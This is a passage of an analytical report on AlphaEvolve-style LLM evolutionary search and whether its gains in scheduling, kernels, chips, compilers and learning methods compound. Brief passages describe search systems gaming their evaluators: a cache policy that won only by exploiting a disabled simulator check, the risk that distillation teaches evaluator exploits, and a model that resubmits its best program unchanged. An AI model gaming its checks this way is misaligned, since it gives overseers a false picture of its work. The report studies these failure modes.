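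When a search stops improving, it has reached the limit of one model working with one scaffold, evaluator and formulation of the problem, and changing the model can move that limit. Moalla and colleagues ran the same loop with different models on 100 research-level statements that mathematicians had already proved. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a budget of $25 per problem, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many with a budget below $9. GPT-5.6 Sol went on to solve 78, while Gemini reached 73 with a budget of $150. Part of the difference in cost may reflect the two companies' prices.

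The comparison by Gideoni and colleagues may show the same effect. Their sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's bounds on four problems for $20 each, but it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generation newer than the models in the original AlphaEvolve. The better model may have reduced the amount of search needed.

A better model cannot improve a solution that is already the best possible, and it may help only a little when people have already worked hard on the problem. In a public contest, programmers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 2,700 seconds to 142.8. PACEvolve, using Gemini 3 Pro, cut it by another 1.8%, to 140.2 seconds.

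A plateau can also come from how the problem is set up. On the uncertainty inequality, every method stopped at 0.3521 until people changed the formulation. Google's quantum agents were similarly restricted in one enzyme simulation, where the specification fixed how the program represented the molecule and so ruled out the kind of change behind several recent advances. A stronger model could perhaps suggest such changes, but the system would have to let it alter that part of the problem, and someone would have to check that the new version was still the right problem to solve.

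A flat curve on one problem is not evidence that self-improvement has run out. A jump when a new model arrives is not yet evidence of compounding either, because it might happen once and leave the search at a new plateau until the next model. To distinguish a one-time jump from compounding, researchers would need to rerun the same search with several successive models, keeping the evaluator and budget fixed.

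Early plateaus also affect how a laboratory should divide its search budget. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective when applied to many loosely related problems at once. If most of the gain on a problem comes early, total gains depend heavily on how many new problems with good evaluators engineers can supply. Companies that train large models have plenty of kernels, schedulers and chip circuits to try.

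## The gains measured in data centres, training and chips

Before announcing AlphaEvolve in May 2025, Google used it on four parts of its own computing systems. The table lists the results Novikov and colleagues reported.

| Target | Compared with | Gain | In use by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for placing jobs on machines | The rule in production | 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources recovered | Across the fleet |
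| Rule for splitting up matrix multiplications | A rule written by experts | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini training time cut by 1% | In Gemini training |
| Arithmetic circuit in the TPU | An already optimised circuit | Unneeded bits removed, no figure given | In an upcoming TPU |
| Attention code for GPUs | The compiler's output | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Not stated |

The percentages aren't comparable. The 0.7% is a share of all Google's computing resources, while the 32% applies to one operation in one model.

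### Placing jobs on machines

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine with enough free processors (CPUs) and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its CPUs are idle. Engineers call those idle CPUs stranded resources, and memory can be stranded in the same way. A scheduler that strands fewer resources can run more jobs on the machines Google already owns.

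The search started from the rule in production and used a simulator of Google's data centres as its evaluator. The winning rule fits in a few lines (names simplified):

```
cpu = job.cpu / machine.free_cpu
mem = job.mem / machine.free_mem
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

The first two lines calculate what share of the machine's free CPUs and free memory the job would take. Borg then favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it.

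| Free on the machine | Share of CPUs | Share of memory | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| 16 CPUs, 10 GB | 0.125 | 0.8 | −7.48 | 14 CPUs, 2 GB |
| 32 CPUs, 128 GB | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | −2.13 | 30 CPUs, 120 GB |

The third machine ranks first. The second ranks last by a wide margin, because the job would use up most of its memory and leave only 2 GB for its 14 remaining CPUs.

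The two ratios at the end of the formula cause that penalty. They add up to 2 when the job would take equal shares of the machine's free CPUs and free memory, and to more as the shares move apart. The other two terms never add up to more than 2, so a good match between job and machine matters more than a lot of free space. If a job would take four times as large a share of memory as of CPUs, the machine scores below −4.25 however much space it has free, while a perfectly matched machine that the job would fill completely scores higher, at −4.

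The second machine is still useful for other jobs. A job that needs 8 CPUs and 5 GB would take half of each resource and score −3 there.

The rule also ranks a large empty machine above an exact fit, the opposite of best fit in the packing example. This looks risky because small jobs scattered over empty machines could leave no room for a large one. Borg combines this score with other objectives, which Novikov and colleagues don't describe, and these may prevent the problem.

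The new rule beat the old one in the held-out test, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources.

This is the best-confirmed of the four results, because a flaw in the simulator could not have produced a gain on real machines. The evidence would be stronger if Novikov and colleagues had explained how they made the comparison. Demand on a large fleet changes constantly, so a simple before-and-after comparison could be off by more than 0.7%, while running both rules side by side would be much more reliable. They also don't say how much capacity was stranded under the old rule. If it was 2% of the fleet, the new rule recovered about a third of it, but if it was 20%, nearly all of it would still be stranded.

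Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the machines. AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do, which matters a lot in a system that every job passes through.

The saving does not grow from year to year. Google recovers the same 0.7% each year for as long as the rule stays in use and suits the workloads.

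Only part of the benefit goes to AI, because Google's fleet also runs services such as Search and Gmail. The rule is also based on CPUs and memory, not on the accelerator chips that do most of the computation in training Gemini.

### Splitting up the matrix multiplications

The second target was the rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. Larger tiles let the chip use each number more times after loading it from slow memory, but they take up more of the chip's scarce fast memory.

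Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 128 × 128 tiles requires loading about 1.07 billion numbers in total. Using 512 × 512 tiles reduces that to 268 million, but each output tile needs 16 times as much space.

Large tiles can also waste work at the edges. If the output is 640 × 640, five tiles of 128 cover each side exactly. With tiles of 512, each side takes two, which cover 1,024, so a kernel that always computes whole tiles would discard 61% of the numbers it computed.

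Besides these two effects, a good rule has to account for three things Novikov and colleagues mention: the memory that neighbouring operations need, extra operations built into the same kernel, and details of how the compiler works.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs. To get realistic test cases, the team automatically collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users were working with. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the other half were held out for testing. The held-out test covers new shapes from the same users, so it doesn't show how the rule would perform on the next generation of chips.

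The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. Google put the new rule into production. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the 23% counts every shape equally or weights common ones more heavily. The 1% is more informative because it depends on the shapes that Gemini's training uses.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saves only 1%

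The gap between the two figures follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a part of a job takes a fraction p of the total time, and that part becomes s times as fast, the job takes

new time = (1 − p) + p/s

of the original time. The fraction saved is therefore

saving = p × (1 − 1/s)

For Gemini, the saving is 0.01 and s is 1.23, so p is 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, p is 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took about 5% of training time before the change. This estimate is rough because the reported 1% could be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between about 2% and 8%.

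The table uses the 5.3% figure to show what further work on this kernel could save.

| Speed of the kernel | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% |

Even a kernel that took no time would save only about 5% of the original training time. Each further 23% speedup would also save less than the one before. A second would save about 0.8% of the original training time, because the kernel is already a smaller part of the total.

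Larger savings have to come from other parts of the training process. If engineers could make every part 1.23 times as fast, training would take 19% less time. That would require a separate improvement, with its own evaluator, for each of the many operations, and some of them may already run nearly as fast as they can.

A 1% saving in training time can still easily pay for the search. It would save about $1 million on a $100 million training run, if cost falls in line with time. Testing 5,000 candidates for an hour each, at $2 an hour, would cost $10,000. Both sums are illustrative, since Google hasn't published the cost of the run or the search. The saving also recurs in every later run that uses the same kernel.

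### The engineers' time

AlphaEvolve also shortened the work of optimising the kernel. Novikov and colleagues report a drop from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments, but Google DeepMind's public announcement (2025) gave the starting figure as weeks of expert effort. If the automated experiments took three days, for example, the speedup would be sevenfold from a starting point of three weeks and about thirtyfold from three months.

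This gain is separate from the 1%. A faster kernel makes training cheaper, while faster optimisation lets engineers tune more kernels or prepare them sooner for a new chip. The second gain could be more valuable, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Novikov and colleagues timed the kernel on real hardware, whereas the months are an estimate of how long the work would normally take. They also don't say whether the days include setting up the evaluator and reviewing the result.

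### A chip circuit and an attention kernel

The third target was an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's design in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, to reduce its area and power use without changing its results.

AlphaEvolve found a simple way to rewrite a circuit to remove unnecessary bits. A circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 15, for instance, needs only five bits for the sum, which is at most 30. A sixth bit would take up space without carrying any information. TPU designers checked that the rewritten circuit was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

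Software that Google runs later in the design process found the same improvement independently. The finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, so this result shows that the method can make a valid change to a real chip design, but not that it made the chip better. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for area or power. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) were less careful in Google's later marketing piece, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, where they wrote that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of the next TPUs by discovering more efficient circuits.

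The fourth target was attention, the operation in which a language model works out how strongly each token relates to the others. Many models use an efficient version called FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve worked on the code that Google's compiler had produced for FlashAttention and had already heavily optimised. This kind of code is meant for debugging, and engineers rarely edit it by hand.

The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The public announcement gives the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%. Both speedups apply to inference (running a trained model to answer requests) in a single configuration of one model on GPUs. Neither figure measures training speed on TPUs.

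Novikov and colleagues don't report how much faster the whole model ran. By Amdahl's law, making a kernel 1.32 times as fast saves 2.4% of the total running time if the kernel took 10% of it, and 9.7% if it took 40%. They also say the changes could be added to compilers in the future, so the result may not have been in use when they wrote.

### What Google added in 2026

Google has not published newer figures for the fleet or for Gemini's training. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures in December 2025. The posts from May and July 2026 describe other uses.

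In their May post, Novikov and colleagues give an example of AlphaEvolve's regular use in TPU design. They quote Jeff Dean describing a circuit as counterintuitive and efficient enough to go straight into the next generation of chips. That sounds like more than removing spare bits, but again there is no figure for area, power or speed.

The same post says that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Spanner, Google's distributed database, by 20%. Spanner stores new data in sorted files and merges those files from time to time, so it writes the same data more than once. Write amplification is the amount written to storage divided by the amount in the original request. If a 1 GB request used to cause 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB. AlphaEvolve did this by changing the rules for when and how to merge. Merging less often can make reading slower, and the post doesn't say whether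 that happened.

#### Cache policies in two days

Another of the May results concerns caches, the small, fast memories next to a processor. When a cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to discard. According to the post, AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, where people had needed months.

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same work. The evaluator was a simulated four-core processor running recorded activity from 11 Google workloads. The baseline was a simple policy that discards whatever the processor has gone longest without using.

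| Policy | Speed compared with the simple policy |
|---|---|
| Mockingjay, the starting program | 9.5% slower |
| SHiP, the best earlier policy on these workloads | 2.9% faster |
| AlphaEvolve's policy after four days | 5.4% faster |
| AlphaEvolve's policy after two days | 8.2% faster |

The last two rows show separate searches, and the shorter search did better. It beat SHiP by 5.3%, the figure Gupta and colleagues give as their main result.

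The test of the policy used longer stretches of the same 11 workloads, so the result may not carry over fully to others. The test also ran on a simulated general-purpose processor. Google would have to build the policy into a chip before it could save any computing time, and the simulator doesn't model how much area the policy would need or what clock speed it would allow.

Much of the gain comes from the workloads. Human designers had tuned Mockingjay for SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs, and it did badly on Google's data-centre workloads. When Gupta and colleagues ran the search on SPEC 2006, it took 18 days to find a policy that beat Mockingjay, by only 0.9%. That is about the usual margin between successive records, and they estimate that people took three to five times as long to develop the earlier policies.

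Part of the work was checking that the simulated gains were real. An earlier policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but only because it sent data past the cache in a way the simulator didn't support. The data was lost, which saved the processor the time it would have spent writing it to memory. The simulator had a check for this, but the researchers had compiled it with settings that removed the check to make the simulator run faster.

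#### Smaller programs

According to the May post, AlphaEvolve also produced compiler insights that made software nearly 9% smaller. This figure seems to come from *Magellan*, in which Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write rules for inlining. A compiler inlines a function by replacing a call to it with a copy of its code. This usually makes the program longer, but if the program calls the function in only one place, the compiler can delete the original, which makes the program shorter.

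With the best rule, more than ten of Google's production programs were on average 8.79% smaller than with the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. But Google already had a neural network for this task, which made the same programs 8.52% smaller. Switching from the neural network to the new rule would shrink a program by only another 0.3%.

The new rule's main advantage is that it is ordinary code, so engineers can maintain it like any other part of the compiler, without a neural network to train and integrate. It has 143 lines, against 2,115 for LLVM's standard rule, though the standard rule also serves other goals. The new rule also held up over time, giving reductions of 5.75% to 5.95% on four monthly versions of one search program.

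Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that never inlined anything and stalled with programs running 2.4% slower than under LLVM's own rule. A search with Gemini 3 Pro started from the same point and had not beaten LLVM's rule after about a week. When Gemini 3 Pro started instead from the best rule from the first search, programs ended up running 0.61% faster than under LLVM's rule. LLVM's developers have worked on inlining for decades, so there may have been little left to gain.

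Two early experiments in the Magellan work are closer to AI training, because they involve XLA, the compiler that Google uses for neural networks. In one, AlphaEvolve wrote rules for choosing among equivalent versions of a computation, and these beat handmade rules by 7%. In the other, its method for dividing a neural network among many TPUs performed about as well as the top entries in a public contest. Neither result measures the time saved in a real training run.

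### Newer kernels for the TPU

The best recent evidence on TPU kernels comes from a different system. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) describes a team of AI agents at Google, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that plans, writes, tests and times whole kernels, whereas AlphaEvolve had only chosen tile sizes.

They tested it on 50 tasks. Without feedback, the model wrote a correct kernel for only 10, even with 100 attempts at each. With feedback from the compiler and the chip, five parallel runs together solved all 50 and beat the standard compiler on 34. Fresh sampling came close to evolution on many of the tasks in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, but it failed on most of these, probably because TPU kernels have strict rules that a model rarely satisfies at the first attempt.

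Human experts had already written kernels for eight of the tasks. The table shows each kernel's speedup over the compiler's version. The MaxKernel column uses the fastest correct kernel from the five runs.

| Kernel | Human experts | MaxKernel |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
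| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| Geometric mean | 2.43 | 2.69 |

MaxKernel's lead on average depends on a single kernel, paged attention. Without it, the experts would lead 2.43 to 2.36. The averages in Wang and colleagues' introduction, 2.32 for MaxKernel and 2.02 for the experts, don't match their detailed results.

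The row for plain matrix multiplication is the most relevant to AlphaEvolve's 23% gain. On this task, neither the experts nor the agents beat the compiler by more than 3%. The two results don't conflict, because AlphaEvolve's gain was over a handwritten rule on a particular set of shapes. But they suggest that AlphaEvolve's success would be hard to repeat where the compiler already does well.

The choice of baseline affects the other results just as much. For one type of layer in an open model, Qwen3-Next, MaxKernel made a training step 4.7 times as fast as code written in JAX, Google's standard software for neural networks. Compared with a hand-written kernel for another model, it reduced the running time by 9%. Only the second result shows what such a system adds in a company that already employs kernel experts.

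These are all benchmark results, and the tests allowed some numerical error. The tolerance was 0.01 for most tasks and up to 0.1 for a few, so engineers would have to check that a kernel was accurate enough before using it to train a large model.

### Customers' results

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. The figures below come from Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, and from the May post. Google sells the product and chose which customers to feature, so the table shows what is possible rather than what is typical. The last column shows whether a figure appears in a quote from the customer or comes only from Google.

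| Customer | Task | Reported gain | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Training a large model | Twice the throughput | Customer |
| Schrödinger | Training and running models of molecular forces | About 4 times as fast | Google |
| Pebble | Predicting how fast a GPU will serve a model | 56% less error | Customer |
| Kinaxis | Forecasting for supply chains | Over 22% better accuracy measures, over 90% less running time | Customer |
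| FM Logistic | Planning routes in warehouses | 10.4% better routes | Customer |
| JetBrains | Speed of programming software | 15–20% | Google |
| WPP | Predicting the success of advertisements | 5–10% better accuracy | Customer |
| Coolblue | Forecasting demand | Over 5% less error | Customer |

Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of an entire training process in three weeks, after testing nearly 6,000 candidates. Google made Gemini's training 1% shorter, but its search changed only the tile rule for one kernel, while Klarna's reworked the design of the model. Google's engineers had also probably optimised their training software far more beforehand, because a small saving is worth much more on a run of Gemini's size.

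Kinaxis got its figures in early tests on benchmark data. Several of the other entries are vague about what improved. "Better accuracy" by 10%, for example, could mean a gain of ten percentage points or of a tenth of the previous value.

### Similar gains at Meta and OpenAI

Other companies have reported similar improvements. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that Meta uses in production to write kernels for several types of accelerator. Its kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the equivalent PyTorch code. The baseline is again general-purpose code, and the range covers tasks from language models to data preparation for recommendation systems, so the highest figure is a poor guide to the effect on Meta's total computing bill.

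OpenAI's example is closer to Google's scheduling rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company used to split the requests on each accelerator into a fixed number of chunks to balance the work among the chip's cores. A fixed number suits some mixtures of long and short requests better than others. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed several weeks of real traffic and wrote new heuristics for dividing the work, which made token generation more than 20% faster.

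If the same hardware now produces 20% more tokens, each token needs about 17% less computing time. That is much larger than the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, and it applies to the whole process of generating tokens, not just one kernel. But the old method was simple, so the first good heuristic could improve on it a lot. OpenAI also doesn't describe an evolutionary search, and a capable agent with good data may have been enough.

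OpenAI says that GPT‑5.5 helped to find and build other improvements to the system that serves it. Researchers at Berkeley had predicted this kind of feedback in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on the use of AI in computer systems research. They argued that AI-driven research could improve AI systems and so produce "a compounding acceleration of the pace of discovery". The gains at Google, Meta and OpenAI support the claim that AI can improve AI systems, but none of the three companies' figures measures whether later discoveries came faster as a result.

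## Ways a discovery can improve the next search

A discovery speeds up later ones only if some of its benefit gets back to the search. It can get back by several routes, which differ in how long they take and who has to agree. The last column shows how far each route has progressed with AlphaEvolve.

| What returns to the search | Earliest benefit | Who decides | Status with AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
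| Computing time | Once a new rule is in use | Engineers and budget holders | In production |
| Better chips | Up to years after the circuit is ready | Chip designers | Circuits accepted for new TPUs |
| Better learning methods | After someone trains a new model with them | Model developers | Tested on small problems |
| Programs to start from | The next search | Whoever sets up the search | Tested on a compiler |
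| Programs to train on | The next base model | Model developers | Proposed in 2025 |
| A retrained model | During the same search | The search code | Tested in similar systems |
| A new search procedure | During the same search | An AI agent or an automatic test | Prompts only |

### Cheaper computing

Google's scheduling and tile rules began saving computing time as soon as engineers put them into use. But the scheduler assigns a freed machine to whatever job is waiting, which will rarely be an AlphaEvolve search.

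Even if a search received its full share of a 1% saving and could test 1% more candidates, it would hardly benefit. Oved and colleagues found that doubling the number of fresh samples improved the best score by at most 4%. On a logarithmic scale, 1% more samples is about 1.4% of a doubling, which at that rate would improve the score by less than 0.06%.

The saving on training is worth more money and could pay for many searches, but a company that spends $100 million on a training run could have afforded them anyway. It is more likely to be short of engineers' time and of problems with good evaluators.

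Novikov and colleagues expected the first gains to ease that shortage by persuading people to set up more problems with robust evaluators, which would lead to more discoveries. Automatic tuning also frees kernel engineers for harder problems. A good tile rule saves researchers from stopping to retune a kernel whenever a matrix changes shape.

AlphaEvolve now has more uses. The white paper described four engineering problems at Google. A year later, Novikov and colleagues listed further uses in cache policies, database storage, compilers, DNA sequencing and electricity grids. Better base models and Google's interest in selling the product may explain part of this growth.

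Google could also spend the saving on training the next Gemini for longer. The search then benefits only when that model is ready and AlphaEvolve's developers switch to it. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0 in May 2025, and papers from early 2026 describe searches with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. None of these papers includes an estimate of how much AlphaEvolve's savings contributed to the newer models. The contribution was probably small, since the saving was 1%.

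### Better chips

According to Novikov and colleagues, designing a chip often takes years. Skilled engineers spend months on one step, rewriting the hardware description to improve speed, power or area. AlphaEvolve could shorten that step, but the rest of the chip must still be designed, and the chip manufactured and installed in data centres, before the better circuit can help train a model that might later run a search.

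If the chip enters service two years after the circuit is ready, and the next model takes six months to train, the search would benefit after two and a half years. AlphaEvolve moved from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3 Pro in about eight months, so its base model would probably change several times in the meantime.

Chip designers have good reason to check each change carefully, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. Novikov and colleagues thank four people for verifying and validating AlphaEvolve's first TPU circuit, and Google has since accepted at least one more of its circuits. There is public evidence that AlphaEvolve's circuits go into chips, but none that they have made a later search cheaper.

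New chips also need new kernels, and faster tuning would shorten the wait between installing a chip and using it well.

### Better learning methods

Besides making training cheaper through faster kernels and chips, a search can find learning methods that produce better results from the same amount of training. In February 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published work on two searches for such methods, one for a component of neural networks and one for algorithms that learn to play games.

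The component was the activation function, a simple curve that each layer of a neural network applies to the weighted sums it computes from its inputs. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Two common choices are ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and GELU, a smoother alternative.

In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) started AlphaEvolve from ReLU. To score a candidate, the evaluator trained small networks on simple mathematical functions and tested them outside the training range, for example training on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and testing on inputs between 0.5 and 1. A limit on arithmetic operations kept the compute needed to run each candidate low.

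One new function, named Turbulent, cut the test error to about a third of ReLU's, from 0.093 to 0.030. The researchers then put their discoveries into established networks and trained those on standard benchmarks. Turbulent did poorly on all of them. The best function overall was GELU-Sinc, which had the highest error of the four new functions they studied most closely in the small tests, at 0.069. Its formula is

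GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx) / 2πx)

This activation function is GELU with a ripple that shrinks as the input moves away from zero. Its clearest advantage came on CLRS-30, which tests whether networks that learned to carry out algorithms on small inputs can handle larger ones. It also improved predictions about molecules, without losing accuracy on images. GELU, which dates from 2016, also beat ReLU, so only part of the improvement over ReLU is new.

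Turbulent failed because it depends on the average and spread of a batch of numbers, and those differ between the synthetic data and real tasks. As the search went on, it produced more functions of this kind, which scored very well in the small tests but badly on images, and some ran out of memory. The most useful functions came from an earlier stage of the search, and no one could have identified them from the small tests alone.

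The second search, in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), had a similar problem. It evolved versions of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. CFR simulates a game many times and shifts towards moves that would have done better in earlier rounds. The evaluator measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply, so lower values are better.

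AlphaEvolve tested its candidates on four games. The researchers then compared the winner, VAD-CFR, with seven algorithms designed by people on those four games and 14 others. VAD-CFR ranked first on 15 of the 18 games and in the top three on the rest. The researchers also removed its parts one at a time. The table converts their results into multiples of the full algorithm's exploitability in a typical game, so a figure above 1 means the change made the algorithm worse.

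| Change to VAD-CFR | Games used in the search | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for fluctuating regrets | 7 | 1.07 |
| No boost to recent regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| No prediction of the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| No rapid forgetting of negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| No delay before averaging strategies | 180,000 | 101 |
| Simplified version with only the last three parts | 6.3 | 0.76 |

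The first two parts mostly helped on the games the search had seen. The simplified version, which leaves them out, was 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on games the search had not seen. Li and colleagues had to find this version themselves, because the evaluator would have ranked it below the original.

The most important part may also be less general than it looks. It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, a cutoff that may suit these tests in particular because each lasted 1,000 rounds. All the games were small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. And since Google doesn't train Gemini with CFR, this discovery can't directly improve AlphaEvolve.

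A new activation function could improve later searches if it were built into Gemini, but this would take longer than with a kernel. Engineers can replace a kernel partway through a training run if the results stay the same. A new activation function requires training a new model, and developers would want to test it on progressively larger networks before a full run. Vitvitskyi and colleagues tested theirs on image, molecule and algorithm tasks, not on language models. They say only that significant improvements of this kind may contribute to more powerful future self-improving systems.

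### Old results as starting points

A quicker route is to start the next search from the last one's best program. In the Magellan compiler project, Chen and colleagues beat LLVM's own inlining rule for speed only when Gemini 3 Pro started from the best rule Gemini 2.5 Pro had found. The newer model and the old rule probably both helped, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had stalled at that rule and Gemini 3 Pro had stalled when it started from nothing. This was only one chain of searches, so luck may have played a part.

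The same project contains a small, direct feedback loop. The new rule made Clang, a compiler, 0.61% faster, and the search has to rebuild the compiler to test new rules. If Google used the new rule to build Clang, a search that now takes a week would finish at most about an hour sooner.

Another search by Chen and colleagues shows that a good starting point can matter little when there is almost nothing to gain. They evolved a rule for the order in which a compiler assigns values to registers, a processor's fastest storage. The search ended with a rule that gives every value the same priority, and its result was within 0.15% of the handmade rule's.

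### Training the next model on the discoveries

During a search, AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs in its base model's prompts but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The next search can reuse those programs, but it starts with the same model.

Novikov and colleagues named a natural next step, distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of a stronger model or system. Here, they would train the next Gemini on what the current Gemini produces with AlphaEvolve's help. The researchers thought this would be valuable in itself and would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve.

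In the toy packing problem, the model needed three rounds to reach the rule that uses 409 boxes. A model trained on that rule might propose it on the first attempt, which would save two rounds on a problem the search had already solved. To help with new problems, the model would have to learn something more general, such as which kinds of edits tend to raise a score. The stored history of a search could provide thousands of examples of successful and unsuccessful edits.

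Distillation could also teach the next model to exploit flaws in the evaluator, if some of the winning programs had scored well that way. Model developers would need to check the programs before training on them. The search would benefit only after the next model was ready. Novikov and colleagues didn't say in May 2026 whether Google had tried distillation.

### Training the model during the search

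Other researchers have trained the model during the search, so that a discovery can improve it sooner. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues mentioned an early system of this kind and said its benefit at AlphaEvolve's scale needed more investigation.

The system with the broadest results is TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) presented in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 programs, the evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely in the next step. A run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500, or 2 cents an attempt.

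Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. A discovery needs only one excellent program, even if all the others fail, so TTT-Discover maximises

log E[exp(βR)]

where R is a program's score, E is the average over attempts and β sets how strongly training favours the best ones. Suppose four attempts score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The simplest form of reinforcement learning weights them in proportion to their scores, so the best attempt gets 40% of the weight. With β = 2, it gets 86%. A high β early in the run makes training unstable, and a low one later makes small improvements hard to learn from, so the system adjusts β as it goes.

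| Problem | Better | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| GPU kernel, A100 chip | Lower | 4,531 µs | | 2,198 µs |
| GPU kernel, H100 chip | Lower | 1,371 µs | | 1,161 µs |
| Programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 | | 0.71 |

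The improvement on Erdős's problem is tiny in absolute terms but roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The A100 kernel runs about twice as fast as the best human entry. The contest result is only 0.01% above the human record.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts. That comparison favours TTT-Discover because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many answers hit the length limit before they were complete.

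TTT-Discover trains a model to solve one problem, not to help with others, and the program the model finds matters more than the model itself. A faster kernel could still reduce the compute that later searches need, but the next search would have to start its own training.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) did test whether the learning carries over. It simplifies AlphaEvolve's loop and trains a single small model during the search. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, yet it improved on AlphaEvolve's results for two problems. For packing 26 circles in a square, it raised the sum of the radii from 2.635863 to 2.635983. For a problem about how strongly a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, it lowered the bound from 1.503164 to 1.503133.

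The circle result is weak evidence for training, because the same system also beat AlphaEvolve on that problem with the model's weights frozen. Better evidence comes from a comparison across tasks. Wang and colleagues ran two models on four problems, three times each, and training consistently beat searching with frozen weights. A model trained on one problem also made faster progress and reached better scores on others. Training that rewarded only correctly formatted answers didn't produce these gains, so the model had learned more than the answer format. But all the problems were mathematical optimisation tasks, and three of the five in the study concerned closely related inequalities, so what a model learns from them may not help it write kernels.

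A model trained during the search can also easily earn a high score by resubmitting the best program unchanged, so ThetaEvolve penalises any program that matches one already in its database.

A search can also get new results cheaply without any training. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve with frozen models, despite the word "reinforced" in its title. The search looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, in which no three rows and three columns cross only at ones. For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, it found an arrangement with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that more was impossible, so 116 is the exact maximum.

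The method settled three such cases and gave lower bounds for 41 more, at $15 to $30 each. It reached the maximum in only four of seven cases where the maximum was already known, so some of the 41 bounds are probably below the true maximum. Cheap models could write a basic program, but Bhan and colleagues needed stronger ones to get close to the maximum. This supports the idea that a better base model helps the search, though they didn't run a controlled comparison.

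People carried experience from one search to another in this project. Bhan and colleagues based their scoring method on one that other researchers had used with AlphaEvolve for a different graph problem.

### Changing the search procedure

AlphaEvolve can evolve instructions for its own prompts, but people still write the code that selects parents, stores programs and picks candidates to test. Changes to that code can have a large effect. In Magellan, Chen and colleagues first had the language model write both the inlining rule and its numerical settings. After a day and a half, the best rule made a program 5.23% smaller. They then gave the settings to an ordinary tuning program, which could try ten combinations without new code from the model. That search passed a 5% reduction in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

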